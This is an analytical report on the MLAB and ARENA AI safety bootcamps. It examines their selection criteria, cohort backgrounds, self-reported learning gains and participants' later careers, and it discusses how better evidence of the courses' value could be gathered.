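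| ARENA 5.0 | About 350 or 330 | 33 | 28 | 9% or 10% | 8% |
| ARENA 6.0 | About 280 | 31 | 27 | 11% | 10% |
| ARENA 7.0 | About 370 | 34, plus 4 people from earlier rounds | 29 | 9% | 7%, excluding the extra 4 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 571 | 35 or 30 | 27 started, 26 finished | 6% or 5% | 5% |

ARENA's reports differ on two of these figures. ARENA counted about 350 applications for the fifth run in its report on that run, but about 330 in its report on the seventh. It gave no reason for the change, which hardly affects the acceptance rate.

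The other discrepancy is within the report on the eighth run, where ARENA says in the summary that it made 30 offers but further down that it selected 35 people, 8 of whom couldn't attend. The higher number is more likely to be right, because 35 minus 8 gives the 27 people who started. ARENA may have made 30 offers at first and another 5 as people withdrew.

ARENA says that it selected 33 people for the fourth run, and 33 attended. Between four and nine people dropped out before each later run, so ARENA probably counted only those who attended the fourth. If 15% of the people with offers had dropped out, as happened before the fifth run, ARENA would have made about 39 offers, or 11% of applications.

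Some people dropped out. ARENA attributed its small fifth cohort, which fell short of the usual target of 30, to visa problems and availability. Before the sixth run, three people deferred to the seventh and one took a job elsewhere. ARENA filled four places on the seventh run with people who had impressed it in earlier rounds but couldn't attend at the time, probably including some of those three.

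Because ARENA aims for about 30 participants each time, its acceptance rate depends mostly on how many people apply. Applications fell before the sixth run, then rose by about 54% between the seventh and eighth. ARENA called the eighth its most competitive round, but a lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a more skilled cohort. Participants on the eighth run rated their starting PyTorch ability at 4.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 on the seventh. ARENA attributes the lower ratings to having accepted many doctoral students from outside AI safety who were especially aware of what they didn't know. This is plausible, and self-ratings are a poor measure of skill.

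### When effective altruism dropped out of the criteria

The table compares what Redwood and ARENA wanted from applicants apart from mathematics and programming.

| Call | Interests and motives |
|---|---|
| MLAB, first run, November 2021 | Effective altruists, including some with a track record in alignment or EA |
| MLAB, second run, May 2022 | Strong preference for people who want to work on alignment or other parts of EA |
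| ARENA 2.0, April 2023 | Care about AI safety and making the future development of AI go well |
| ARENA 3.0, November 2023 | Same |
| ARENA 5.0, January 2025 | Same |
| ARENA 7.0, September 2025 | Genuinely care about the same things, and understand how they might best contribute to technical AI safety |
| ARENA 8.0 and 9.0, 2026 | Same as ARENA 7.0 |

The stated criteria therefore included effective altruism in May 2022 but no longer did by April 2023. The organiser changed from Redwood to ARENA between those dates, and there is no sign that ARENA ever had such a criterion.

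ARENA's own wording has changed much less. In November 2023, ARENA added that it was open to people of all levels of experience, and in 2025 that some experience with machine learning would be ideal. Later in 2025, it replaced its list of guidelines with a statement that it looked for "no single profile". It also began asking applicants how they expected ARENA to help them reach their goals.

The question of how someone can best contribute is better evidence that ARENA wanted people with definite plans than that it wanted effective altruists. Effective altruists typically ask this question, but it also makes sense for any career course.

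### Whether ARENA recruited different people

ARENA's new criteria left out effective altruism, but ARENA hadn't distanced itself from the movement in 2023. It posted its April call on the EA Forum, and a few months later O'Rourke and McDougall still seemed to count it as an EA group. The new wording was therefore probably a different description of much the same people, rather than a sign that ARENA was looking beyond effective altruism.

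Redwood favoured people who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of effective altruism, so someone with no interest in the movement could still be favoured for wanting to work on alignment. ARENA also favoured people who wanted to work on alignment, but not those who wanted to work on other parts of effective altruism. An effective altruist who planned to work on global poverty and just wanted to understand machine learning would have had a better chance at MLAB. In this respect ARENA's criteria are narrower, even though they sound more open to outsiders.

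The applicant pool had probably widened by 2026. ARENA received over 200 more applications than in the previous round, and it noted that many of the people it chose were academics hoping to move into AI safety. ARENA also changed its contact details slightly. For the seventh run, it invited people to message Hindmarch on the EA Forum or LessWrong. For the eighth, it mentioned only LessWrong and email, and for the ninth it added its own Slack group. This fits with ARENA relying less on the EA Forum.

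More applications don't prove that ARENA reached new kinds of people, though. Interest in AI safety could have grown among readers of the same forums, and ARENA can use its mailing list to reach people who already know about it. Keen readers of LessWrong also aren't necessarily effective altruists. ARENA hasn't published how applicants heard about the course or how many identify with effective altruism, so the application numbers alone don't show how much its recruits' ties to the movement have weakened.

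## What backgrounds participants came from

The share of experienced software engineers in ARENA's cohorts fell from at least 10 of 33 people on the fourth run, in 2024, to 4 of 26 on the eighth, in 2026. Most people on the eighth run were doctoral students or already involved in AI safety. Later cohorts may still have drawn more people from ordinary software and machine learning careers than the first MLAB and ARENA 2.0, which had many students.

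### Students on the early runs

According to Redwood Research, about two thirds of the participants in the first MLAB (roughly 19 of 28) were students who couldn't take a job straight away. Redwood expected equal numbers of students and professionals in the second MLAB, but no count of the actual participants was found.

ARENA 2.0 seems to have had a similar mix to the first MLAB. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that many participants were undergraduates, and that some planned to return to undergraduate or graduate degrees that autumn. They didn't say how many participants were students or what the others did. There is no known breakdown of the 11 people on the third run.

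ARENA's later cohorts had proportionally fewer students than the first MLAB. Full-time students, including doctoral students, made up 11 of the 27 participants in the sixth run, 13 of the 29 in the seventh and 10 of the 26 in the eighth, or between 38% and 45% of each cohort. The first two shares may be slightly too high because ARENA's figures for those runs included people who had recently finished their doctorates.

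This is the best evidence for the claim, since a course that admits fewer students has more places for people with jobs. But those jobs weren't necessarily at ordinary software companies.

### The cohorts from 2024 to 2026

The table shows how many people in each cohort had a given background, and what percentage of the cohort they were. A dash means ARENA's written account has no figure.

| Run | Participants | Over a year as a software engineer | Doctorate, finished or in progress | Already in AI safety | Other full-time students | Data scientists |
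|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 33 | At least 10 (30%) | 4 (12%) | – | – | – |
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 5 (18%) | 11 (39%) | 8 (29%) | At least 1 | – |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 6 (22%) | 7 (26%) | 1 (4%) | 7 (26%) | 3 (11%) |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | 7 (24%) | 7 (24%) | 3 (10%) | 6 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 4 (15%) | 12 (46%) | 8 (31%) | 2 (8%) | None listed |

The share of engineers fell after the fourth run, rose slightly over the next two and fell again on the eighth. The first fall was at least as large as it looks, because ARENA counted only engineers with more than four years' experience for the fourth run and used a one-year threshold after that. Counting any engineers with two or three years' experience would have raised the fourth run's figure above 10.

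The columns overlap, so they don't add up to the size of the cohort. A doctoral student who had worked for two years at a software company would be in both the second and third columns of figures. On the fifth run, some of the 8 alignment researchers were probably also among the 11 people with or working towards doctorates. ARENA's lists also contain small errors. For example, the occupations listed for the seventh run add up to 30, although only 29 people took part.

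Counting participants by past experience can also give quite different results from counting them by current work. Four people on the eighth run had spent over a year as software engineers, but ARENA listed only one participant as working in that job when the course began. At least three of the four had therefore left software engineering before ARENA, perhaps for a doctorate or an AI safety fellowship.

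The share of participants with technology jobs doesn't rise either if data scientists and cybersecurity specialists are counted with those employed as software engineers at the time. The total is 10 of 27 on the sixth run, 9 of 29 on the seventh and 2 of 26 on the eighth. ARENA listed another six people on the eighth run as "other". Even if all six had ordinary technology jobs, the share would be 31%, the same as on the seventh run if nobody in its own "other" group had one.

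The machine learning part of the claim is harder to test, because ARENA doesn't count machine learning engineers separately. One indirect measure is how many people skipped the optional first week, which ARENA allows only for those who already know the basics. Eight people skipped it on the fourth run, then five, four and six on the next three, and two on the eighth. If more participants had come from machine learning jobs, more would probably have skipped it. Before the course, participants rated their knowledge of neural networks at 6.8 out of 10 on the fifth and sixth runs, 6.2 on the seventh and 5.7 on the eighth.

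Neither measure is precise, partly because some people skip the first week when they can't get the time off. But both suggest that the number of machine learning professionals is not growing.

### More people with advanced degrees

The number of participants with or working towards doctorates rose sharply in ARENA's fifth cohort and again in its eighth. The fifth included people from pure mathematics and neuroscience, and the eighth, from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. ARENA called the eighth its "most academically senior cohort to date", which is correct if seniority is measured by doctorates.

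A few participants knew enough to teach part of the course. According to ARENA, Liza Tennant, who had done a doctorate at University College London, gave a guest talk in the reinforcement learning week of the fifth run while taking part in it. Alex Modell of Imperial College London, a participant in the sixth run, gave a guest talk in its interpretability week.

ARENA gave a full breakdown of people's highest degrees for three runs.

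| Highest degree | ARENA 4.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 55% | 9 (31%) | 6 (23%) |
| Master's | 34% | 12 (41%) | 8 (31%) |
| Doctorate | 13% | 7 (24%) | 12 (46%) |

The fall in the first row is the closest thing to a steady trend in ARENA's data, but it covers only three runs and could be partly due to a change in counting. For the seventh and eighth runs, ARENA included degrees still in progress, so someone halfway through a master's was in the second row. For the fourth run, it may have put such people in the first row. The figures also contain minor mistakes. Those for the fourth run add up to 102%, more than rounding can explain, and those for the seventh leave out one person.

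The academic calendar may explain some of the changes. The two runs with the most people from doctoral research began in late April and late May, while the other three began in September or January. Doctoral students may find it easier to attend once most of the year's teaching is over. The sixth run, in September 2025, had four undergraduates, while the fifth and seventh had one each. The sixth took place mostly before the autumn term at many universities, whereas the fifth overlapped with the summer exam season.

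ARENA hasn't suggested this explanation, and five runs are too few to test it. ARENA instead said that undergraduates had performed exceptionally well in selection for the sixth run, and that it had noticed more young applicants with impressive skills over several rounds. Participants in the sixth run ranged from an 18-year-old student to a 53-year-old who had worked in software, management consulting and academia.

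### What ARENA said about its earlier cohorts

In its report on the eighth run, ARENA described previous cohorts as "weighted towards mid-career software engineers" who wanted to move into AI safety. That description fits the fourth run best, since nearly a third of that cohort had more than four years' experience, but not the fifth, which had four full-time engineers and twice as many alignment researchers. On the sixth run, students slightly outnumbered engineers, even without counting doctoral students.

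ARENA said mid-career engineers made up "a large proportion" of its seventh cohort, but seven of the 29 participants were engineers, the same number as were current or recent doctoral students. "Mid-career" also seems a loose description, since ARENA counted anyone with at least a year's experience and said the vast majority of the cohort were between their mid-twenties and early thirties.

On the published numbers, ARENA's description of its earlier cohorts is too broad. The staff may have been thinking of participants' plans as well as their numbers. Engineers who leave steady jobs to retrain are easy to remember because they are the people the course was meant to help. The staff also know things about participants that don't appear in a list of occupations.

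The share of experienced engineers rose from 18% to 22% to 24% over the three ARENA runs ending with the seventh, which finished in February 2026. This was an increase of only two people, from five to seven, and the share fell below 18% in the next run. When the seventh run ended, the rise could have looked like a trend, especially since ARENA had just praised engineers for combining technical skill with enthusiasm.

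### How much chance could explain

Between the fifth run and the eighth, 22 of the 110 participants had over a year's experience as software engineers, which is exactly 20%. Suppose that ARENA chose each cohort of 28 at random from a very large pool in which 20% of people were engineers. A cohort would have 5.6 engineers on average, but the number would vary from run to run. The probability of getting exactly k engineers is:

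C(28, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(28 − k)

Here C(28, k) is the number of different ways to choose k people out of 28. For four engineers, there are 20,475 ways, and the formula gives:

20,475 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8²⁴ ≈ 0.155

About 15% of cohorts would therefore have exactly four engineers, about 66% would have four to seven, and about 95% would have two to nine. One cohort could be 7% engineers and the next 32% without any change in the pool.

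ARENA counted 5, 6, 7 and 4 engineers on those four runs, so chance could easily explain the differences. It might even explain the fourth run, since at the same rate of 20%, a cohort of 33 would have 10 or more engineers about 11% of the time. But the count for that run would probably have been higher if ARENA had included everyone with over a year's experience, and chance would then be a less likely explanation.

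Chance is also a less convincing explanation for the changes in doctorates. Over the five runs, 41 of 143 participants (29%) had a doctorate or were working towards one. At that rate, a cohort of 33 would include four or fewer such participants only about 2% of the time. One unusually low count is less surprising among five runs, but the eighth run was also well above the average. There was probably a change in who applied, whom ARENA chose or who could attend.

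### Who applied and whom ARENA chose

ARENA publishes the backgrounds of its participants, but not of all its applicants. Engineers could have become a larger share of applicants while ARENA accepted fewer of them, so the claim about conventional careers might be true of applicants even though it isn't true of participants.

ARENA said the fall in engineers on its fifth run was "not a deliberate choice", but that its selection process might explain it. ARENA preferred applicants who had already engaged with AI safety, which would have helped people who had done research in the field. Four members of the cohort had published work on AI safety.

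In the same report, ARENA said that it had chosen more experienced people on average because of what it learned from the fourth run. It wanted people who could contribute to AI safety very soon. This seems to conflict with having fewer engineers, unless ARENA mainly meant experience in research or AI safety. If so, it did in a sense choose to have fewer engineers by preferring people with more of that experience, even if it never set out to turn engineers away.

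The selection process doesn't fully explain the differences between runs. The sixth run had only one alignment researcher, although ARENA still said that it favoured people with substantial engagement in technical AI safety. Some of the difference could come from how ARENA categorised participants. For the fourth run, its staff judged from CVs who was doing alignment research, and counted only those doing it full-time. For the eighth, the AI safety category also included people who had recently finished a fellowship, who might have been counted under "other" in an earlier run.

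Engineers may also be more likely than doctoral students to turn down a place, because they may have to take unpaid leave, while a student may only need a supervisor's agreement. This is a guess, since ARENA hasn't said whether they do.

### A job doesn't show whether someone is an effective altruist

The occupation figures can't show how many participants belonged to effective altruism (EA), because a software engineer might run a local EA group and a full-time alignment researcher might have no interest in the movement. Even a large rise in the share of engineers wouldn't have shown that ARENA was moving away from EA.

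It could even have shown the opposite, because effective altruism encourages some programmers to change careers. A course that recruited only effective altruists could still fill most of its places with software engineers.

ARENA's reports on the second run and on the fourth to eighth runs don't include the number of participants who considered themselves effective altruists. The closest figure is from the seventh run, where ARENA listed one "effective altruism field-builder". Field-building means bringing people into a field or movement and helping them contribute to it.

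This entry shows that at least one person whose job was to build the effective altruism movement joined ARENA in January 2026. It shows almost nothing about whether the other 28 participants were effective altruists, because many people in the movement have other jobs. For the same reason, the eighth run may have included effective altruists even though its list doesn't include this job title. Someone with that job could even have been among the six people listed under "other".

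ARENA could get a much better answer by asking participants directly, ideally anonymously and after they had accepted their places, because a question on the application form might look like a test. It would have to ask about both involvement and identity, since some people who take part in the movement do not use the label.

### How people describe coming to ARENA

A few participants' comments in ARENA's reports hint at their backgrounds. One person on the fifth run had "read about rationality and safety stuff a lot" beforehand, which suggests they read LessWrong or something similar. Someone on the eighth enjoyed being with "value-aligned people", a phrase effective altruists often use for people who share their aims, though others use it too. A participant on the fourth run, however, had felt like "an outsider to the field" with no connections in it.

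These comments show that the cohorts included people who had followed the subject for some time and people who knew hardly anyone in the field. They are too few to measure anything, and ARENA chose which ones to publish.

The most detailed recent account, *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program* (Zhang, 2026), is by a software engineer who studied the material alone. Zhang had learned some machine learning during a master's degree, before GPT-2 came out, and began studying interpretability with an AI tutor in 2026 after concluding that AI safety was probably the most important problem for humanity. Others in Seattle's AI safety community also wanted to work through ARENA's course.

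Zhang wasn't in any of the cohorts, so the table can't include this account. But it shows why the two parts of the claim need separate evidence. Zhang had a conventional career and studied ARENA's material because of a belief about AI that many effective altruists share. Neither fact is enough to tell whether Zhang is an effective altruist.

A report on the ninth run could show whether the eighth run's academic cohort was a one-off. When ARENA advertised that run, it said recent participants had come from diverse academic and professional backgrounds and that it intended this to continue. ARENA was already recruiting for ARENA 10.0 by 30 November 2026, when Zhang linked to a call for applicants.

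## What participants learned and did next

Participants in ARENA's fifth to eighth runs rated their skills in the three main subjects about three points higher out of 10 at the end of the course than at the start. They also thought learning the same material alone would have taken them more than twice as long. ARENA hasn't published test results to support these judgements. There is also little public information about what graduates of either bootcamp did in the long run.

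### How ARENA measures learning

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and again on the last day. In both surveys, participants rate their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table shows the average ratings before and after.

| Subject | ARENA 5.0 | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 5.0 to 7.4 | 5.1 to 7.1 | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
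| Interpretability | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evals | 3.9 to 7.5 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

Three of these figures are slightly uncertain. ARENA gives the eighth run's final interpretability rating as 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another. In its report on the sixth run, ARENA also gives lower starting ratings of 3.4 for interpretability and 3.9 for evals. These match the fifth run's figures, so ARENA probably left them in by mistake when it reused the earlier report.

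The fourth run isn't in the table because ARENA reported participants' ratings of their own skills only for the end of the run, and the ratings were out of 7. The ratings averaged 5.6 for interpretability tasks, 5.4 for reinforcement learning and 6.0 for evals, but they don't measure how much participants improved.

In interpretability and reinforcement learning, participants' confidence rose more for specific tasks than for the whole subject. In the eighth run, it rose from 3.3 to 7.9 for building a DQN and from 2.9 to 7.6 for building a PPO agent. The task ratings are probably more reliable, because someone who has just built a DQN knows they have done it, while the same week may also have shown them how much more there is to learn about reinforcement learning. However, building something with a partner and a TA nearby is easier than building it alone six months later.

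A rating may also rise a lot because the subject is fairly easy, rather than because the teaching is especially good. Evals had the highest final rating of the three main subjects on every run in the table, yet participants consistently thought it was the easiest to learn without ARENA.

Participants rated the eighth run, which had an expanded course, lower than the previous cohort had rated theirs. The rating for how well they had achieved their goals fell from 8.9 to 8.2, and the rating for enjoyment from 9.7 to 8.8. About ten of the 26 participants criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, though a similar number praised them. The extra material may have contributed to the lower ratings, but the two cohorts also had quite different backgrounds.

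### How long the material would take alone

ARENA asks participants how many weeks they would have needed to learn each subject equally well by themselves. These are their average estimates.

| Subject | ARENA 4.0 | ARENA 5.0 | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
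| Evals | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total, as ARENA reported it | 10.2 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The fourth run's estimates add up to 10.8, and ARENA doesn't explain why it reported 10.2. Since ARENA spends one week on each subject, participants thought they had learned between 2.3 and 2.7 times as fast as they would have alone.

Participants' estimate of how long it would take to learn the interpretability material alone fell by almost a week in the eighth run, even though ARENA had added material. Some participants had reached only about half of the interpretability material, so they may have been estimating the time for that half. The estimate for reinforcement learning rose slightly, which makes it less likely that the interpretability estimate fell because AI tutors had made studying alone easier.

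All these estimates assume that participants would have finished the material on their own. One person on the eighth run said ARENA's main benefit was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Someone on the fifth run had been losing momentum after a week of studying at home, and another participant on the eighth doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone.

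The number of weeks saved is the wrong measure for people like this, because someone who would have given up alone after the first week gains nearly everything ARENA taught them afterwards. By contrast, someone who would have finished alone in 9.6 weeks saves 5.6 weeks by taking the four-week taught course. ARENA could learn more about its value by asking how likely participants were to finish alone, as well as how long it would have taken.

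### What the surveys can't show

ARENA doesn't compare its participants with similar people who didn't attend. The participants were keen enough to apply for a demanding course, so many would probably have learned something in those five weeks anyway. ARENA also tests applicants' programming before admitting them, but doesn't report a skills test at the end.

In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to find measures of success that didn't depend on participants' opinions, and to assess capstone projects for depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clear communication and good coding practice. ARENA's reports on its fourth to eighth runs contain no scores of this kind.

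People's standards also change as they learn. Suppose a participant rates their skill at 5 before the course and 6 afterwards, but then realises that their first rating should have been 2. The surveys record an improvement of one point, but by the participant's new standard they improved by four. After the sixth run, some participants told ARENA that their ratings understated their progress for this reason. ARENA linked the problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it.

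On the seventh run, ARENA began asking participants at the end how accurately they had rated themselves at the start. About equal numbers said their ratings had been accurate, too high and too low. On the eighth run, most said accurate, a significant minority said too low, and only two said too high. ARENA had feared the opposite. Starting ratings that are too low make improvement look larger than it was, so the eighth run's gains may be slightly exaggerated.

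This was a sensible question to add, but ARENA can't use the answers to work out how many points to add or subtract. ARENA could instead ask participants on the last day to rate both their current skill and their skill five weeks earlier. Participants would then use the same standard for both ratings, though after five weeks of hard work they might want to believe they had learned a lot.

A practical test would better show whether the increase in confidence matched an increase in ability. ARENA could give participants a faulty transformer to repair on the first day and a different one on the last, and record how many mistakes they found in an hour. This would take little of the course's time.

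### What MLAB's participants did next

Redwood Research hired three participants and three TAs from the first MLAB. It also made an offer to a fourth participant, who chose a job in effective altruism outside alignment. Only about nine of the 28 participants could start work immediately, because the others were students. If all four offers went to people who could start immediately, Redwood wanted to hire nearly half of that group.

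This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, because Redwood had watched these people work for three weeks and was willing to pay their salaries. But it doesn't show how much they learned, since they might have been just as employable before the course. Redwood also said in May 2022 that several participants were working full-time on alignment, without giving a number. It published no similar figures for the second run.

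In 2023, a group of critics from outside Redwood argued that it had produced too little good research for its large budget and had too few experienced machine learning researchers. They still described its recruitment efforts, including MLAB, as relatively successful. They had no obvious reason to flatter the course, but they seem to have judged it mainly by its reputation.

Someone at ARC Evals, the group that became METR, replied to the critics that MLAB was the best learning experience they had ever had by a fairly wide margin. The writer was almost certainly Beth Barnes, who led the group, and the reply supports Shlegeris's impression that she found the course helpful. She also wrote that Redwood's bootcamps, applicants and former staff were ARC Evals's largest source of recruits, accounting for three employees and two people on work trials. It is unclear how many of the five had attended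 MLAB, and Barnes said she was socially very close to people at Redwood.

Another person who attended over the summer was impressed by the quality but got only a moderate amount out of it, and thought they would have benefited much more a year or two earlier. They also suspected that running such courses might distract Redwood from its main work, which may be one reason Redwood stopped running them.

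### Jobs after ARENA

About a year after ARENA's first run, McDougall was pleased with what its five full-time participants had gone on to do. Between them, they had done internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, worked with the researcher Owain Evans, joined MATS and received funding for independent research. One had found an interpretability job at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source models.

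After the second run, OpenAI's dangerous capability evaluations team hired one participant, and another reached the final interviews for a research engineering job at DeepMind. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic also asked ARENA to recommend candidates. This suggests employers valued these skills, though both companies also needed people for work that had little to do with safety.

From the fourth run onwards, ARENA's reports give a count of what participants were doing or planning at the end.

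| Run | Full-time AI safety positions | When they got them | In hiring processes | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 4 of 33 | Not stated | Not stated | 24 |
| ARENA 5.0 | 8 of 28 | Mostly before the course | Not stated | 19 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 4 of 27 | Not stated | At least 2 | 23 |
| ARENA 7.0 | None reported | – | 4 | 24 or 25 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 6 of 26 | All before the course | 6 | 13 |

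These positions include jobs and some doctorates, all due to begin within four months. Altogether, 22 of the 143 participants had one. Of those 22, all six on the eighth run and at least five of the eight on the fifth already had their offers when they arrived. ARENA could therefore have helped at most 11 people get a full-time position by the last day, and some of those 11 may also have had offers beforehand.

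ARENA may still have helped the others do their jobs better. It said that participants in the fifth run who had job offers came largely because the course would prepare them for their new work. Their employers could probably judge that benefit, which a count of jobs can't measure.

Participants or ARENA credited the course with at least five hiring processes and one part-time job across the last three runs. ARENA called the two hiring processes from the eighth run "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs people wouldn't have got otherwise. That was premature, because neither person had a job yet.

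The last day of a course is also too early to measure its effects on careers. Most participants were still applying for jobs or planning to, and students might not look for work for another year. ARENA's figures could therefore greatly understate how many people eventually found jobs. They could also give too hopeful a picture of people's plans, since someone who has just spent five weeks among AI safety researchers may be more enthusiastic than they will be after several rejections.

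Participants became more confident that AI safety was right for them. Their average confidence rating rose from 7.4 to 8.7 on the eighth run and by 0.4 to 0.7 on each of the four runs before it. ARENA took this as a sign that the course helps people test whether the field suits them. But spending time with people who care about AI safety could also make participants more confident, whether or not the work suits them.

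### The missing follow-up

O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants in the second run about six months after it ended. They wanted to know what people were doing, whether ARENA had helped them get there, and whether the skills and contacts they had gained were useful. There is no public record of the results, or of any later survey that followed a whole cohort.

A follow-up would have been especially useful for testing McDougall's prediction that few graduates would be working on AI capabilities a year later. Someone in the same discussion had argued that a year was too short, because people who first looked for safety work might move into capabilities after two or three years of unstable funding.

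ARENA knows what some of its graduates are doing, since it arranges for earlier participants who now work in AI safety to talk to current ones. Liza Tennant, who took part in the fifth run, had become a researcher at Google DeepMind by the sixth. But she knew enough about reinforcement learning to give a talk on it as a participant, so she might well have got the job without ARENA. A list of successful graduates also leaves out people who looked for work and didn't find any.

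### Whether ARENA mainly selects good people

A former ARENA participant and TA, now a research manager at MATS, argued in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that the course is most useful as a signal to other programmes. ARENA is hard to get into, so a fellowship that sees it on someone's application can assume they are fairly capable, even if the course taught them nothing.

The research manager gave two reasons for thinking this. First, many participants had already done AI safety research before ARENA, so it was unclear why they needed an introductory course. Second, at least four people had gone from the two-week ARBOx course to competitive fellowships (one to Anthropic's programme, one to MATS and two to LASR). If two weeks were enough, the other three weeks of ARENA might add little.

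James Hindmarch, who runs ARENA, replied that neither fact was good evidence of signalling. He thought the success of ARBOx's graduates could just as easily show that a structured course makes people better applicants. He also pointed to participants' reports that they had improved at particular tasks that matter in research.

The research manager then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word. They suspected that the four ARBOx graduates would probably have got their fellowships anyway. If ARENA only selects people who would have succeeded without it, neither its name nor its teaching makes any difference, whereas if it is a signal, its name helps people get places.

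For example, suppose 40% of the people ARENA accepts would get a fellowship without the course, compared with 10% of those it rejects. Even if ARENA taught nothing and the people awarding fellowships had never heard of it, its graduates would get fellowships four times as often as the applicants it rejected. So we can't tell from their success which explanation is right.

An ARBOx organiser provided some evidence that the courses teach people something. On average, participants rated the statement that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills 9.15 out of 10, much higher than they rated its signalling benefits. Those with more research experience found ARBOx no less useful. But participants can't see how a fellowship judges their applications, so they can't easily tell how much the course's name helped them.

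Another commenter argued that people who take ARENA after MATS can't be doing it for the signal, because MATS already provides a better one. The research manager replied that taking ARENA after MATS would look odd and might count against an applicant. If so, that strengthens the commenter's argument, since those people must have wanted something else from the course.

### Exercises or research sprints

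The research manager also argued that ARENA's exercises teach the wrong skills for research, because they have right answers and ready-made tests. The proposed course would have four one-week research projects, on interpretability, evals, models trained to misbehave, and a subject of each participant's choice. An optional week beforehand would cover practical skills such as using AI coding tools and estimating how many graphics chips an experiment needs.

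Applicants would have to know ARENA's existing material before they arrived, and an automated quiz could check this. Another commenter calculated that someone doing one set of exercises every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The research manager replied that people could get most of the benefit from a few sets and skim the rest.

A participant who had since completed MATS largely agreed with the criticism. They thought the most valuable material would fit into a week, and that solving ARENA's exercises hadn't made them much better at research. They most valued the confidence to do research, the validation of being accepted, the people they met and the atmosphere at LISA. They still thought most people interested in AI safety would be much better off doing ARENA than not.

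Hindmarch liked the idea of research sprints but thought they should be a separate programme. He accepted that four weeks of sprints would probably be more effective for people who already knew ARENA's material, but he doubted that enough of them would apply, since most people struggle to get through it alone. Several other programmes already focus on research, but few teach the underlying skills. He also thought inexperienced researchers would need at least as much help from staff as ARENA's participants do.

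Redwood's experience with REMIX supports that last point. Redwood's critics had heard that many REMIX projects failed because there wasn't enough mentoring. The proposal would recruit mentors from current MATS participants, who might be supervising people for the first time.

ARENA's surveys don't clearly support either side. Some participants on each of the last three runs wanted more time for capstone projects, and the eighth run's hackathon was popular. But only 3 of that run's 26 participants chose the projects and careers week as their favourite part, compared with 8 of 28 who chose the capstone on the fifth run. Most participants seem to want more research in addition to the exercises, which is hard to fit into five weeks.

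The proposal makes most sense for participants who already have research experience, as eight people in the eighth run did. Hindmarch's argument is more convincing for someone who has never built a transformer. ARENA could serve both groups by letting experienced participants do a sprint instead of a taught week whose material they already know.

### What evidence would settle the argument

ARENA has compared some of its participants with applicants it turned down. Hindmarch said the unpublished results showed that attending made a difference for borderline applicants, but he acknowledged that the difference could come from signalling.

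ARENA could get clearer evidence on the three explanations, which predict different outcomes, by filling some of its places by lottery from borderline applicants it considers equally good. Later, it could give everyone in the lottery the same research task and have researchers mark the results without knowing who had attended.

| If ARENA mainly... | Marks on the research task | Fellowships and jobs |
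|---|---|---|
| Teaches useful skills | Participants do better | Participants get more |
| Sends a signal | No difference | Participants get more |
| Selects people who would succeed anyway | No difference | No difference |

If participants got more jobs without doing better on the task, it could also be because of the people they had met or because they were more willing to apply. A fellowship could check for signalling by removing ARENA's name from half of the ARENA graduates' applications before anyone read them.

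One run would be too small for this experiment. Suppose ARENA randomly chose ten of 20 borderline applicants to attend, and a year later 50% of those who attended were working in AI safety, compared with 30% of the others. With groups this small, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 21 percentage points, so a 20-point gap could easily be due to chance. After six runs there would be 60 people in each group, and the typical shift would fall to about 9 points. At three runs a year, this would take two years of recruitment and another year before the last group's outcomes could be measured.

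Comparing exercises with research sprints would be quicker. ARENA could randomly assign half a cohort to a one-week sprint while the rest did the usual exercises, and have outside researchers mark everyone's capstone projects without knowing who had done which. The research manager admitted that they hadn't really justified their belief that sprints would work much better, and Hindmarch agreed that the question was hard to settle. ARENA would learn more from even a small trial than from the surveys it uses now.
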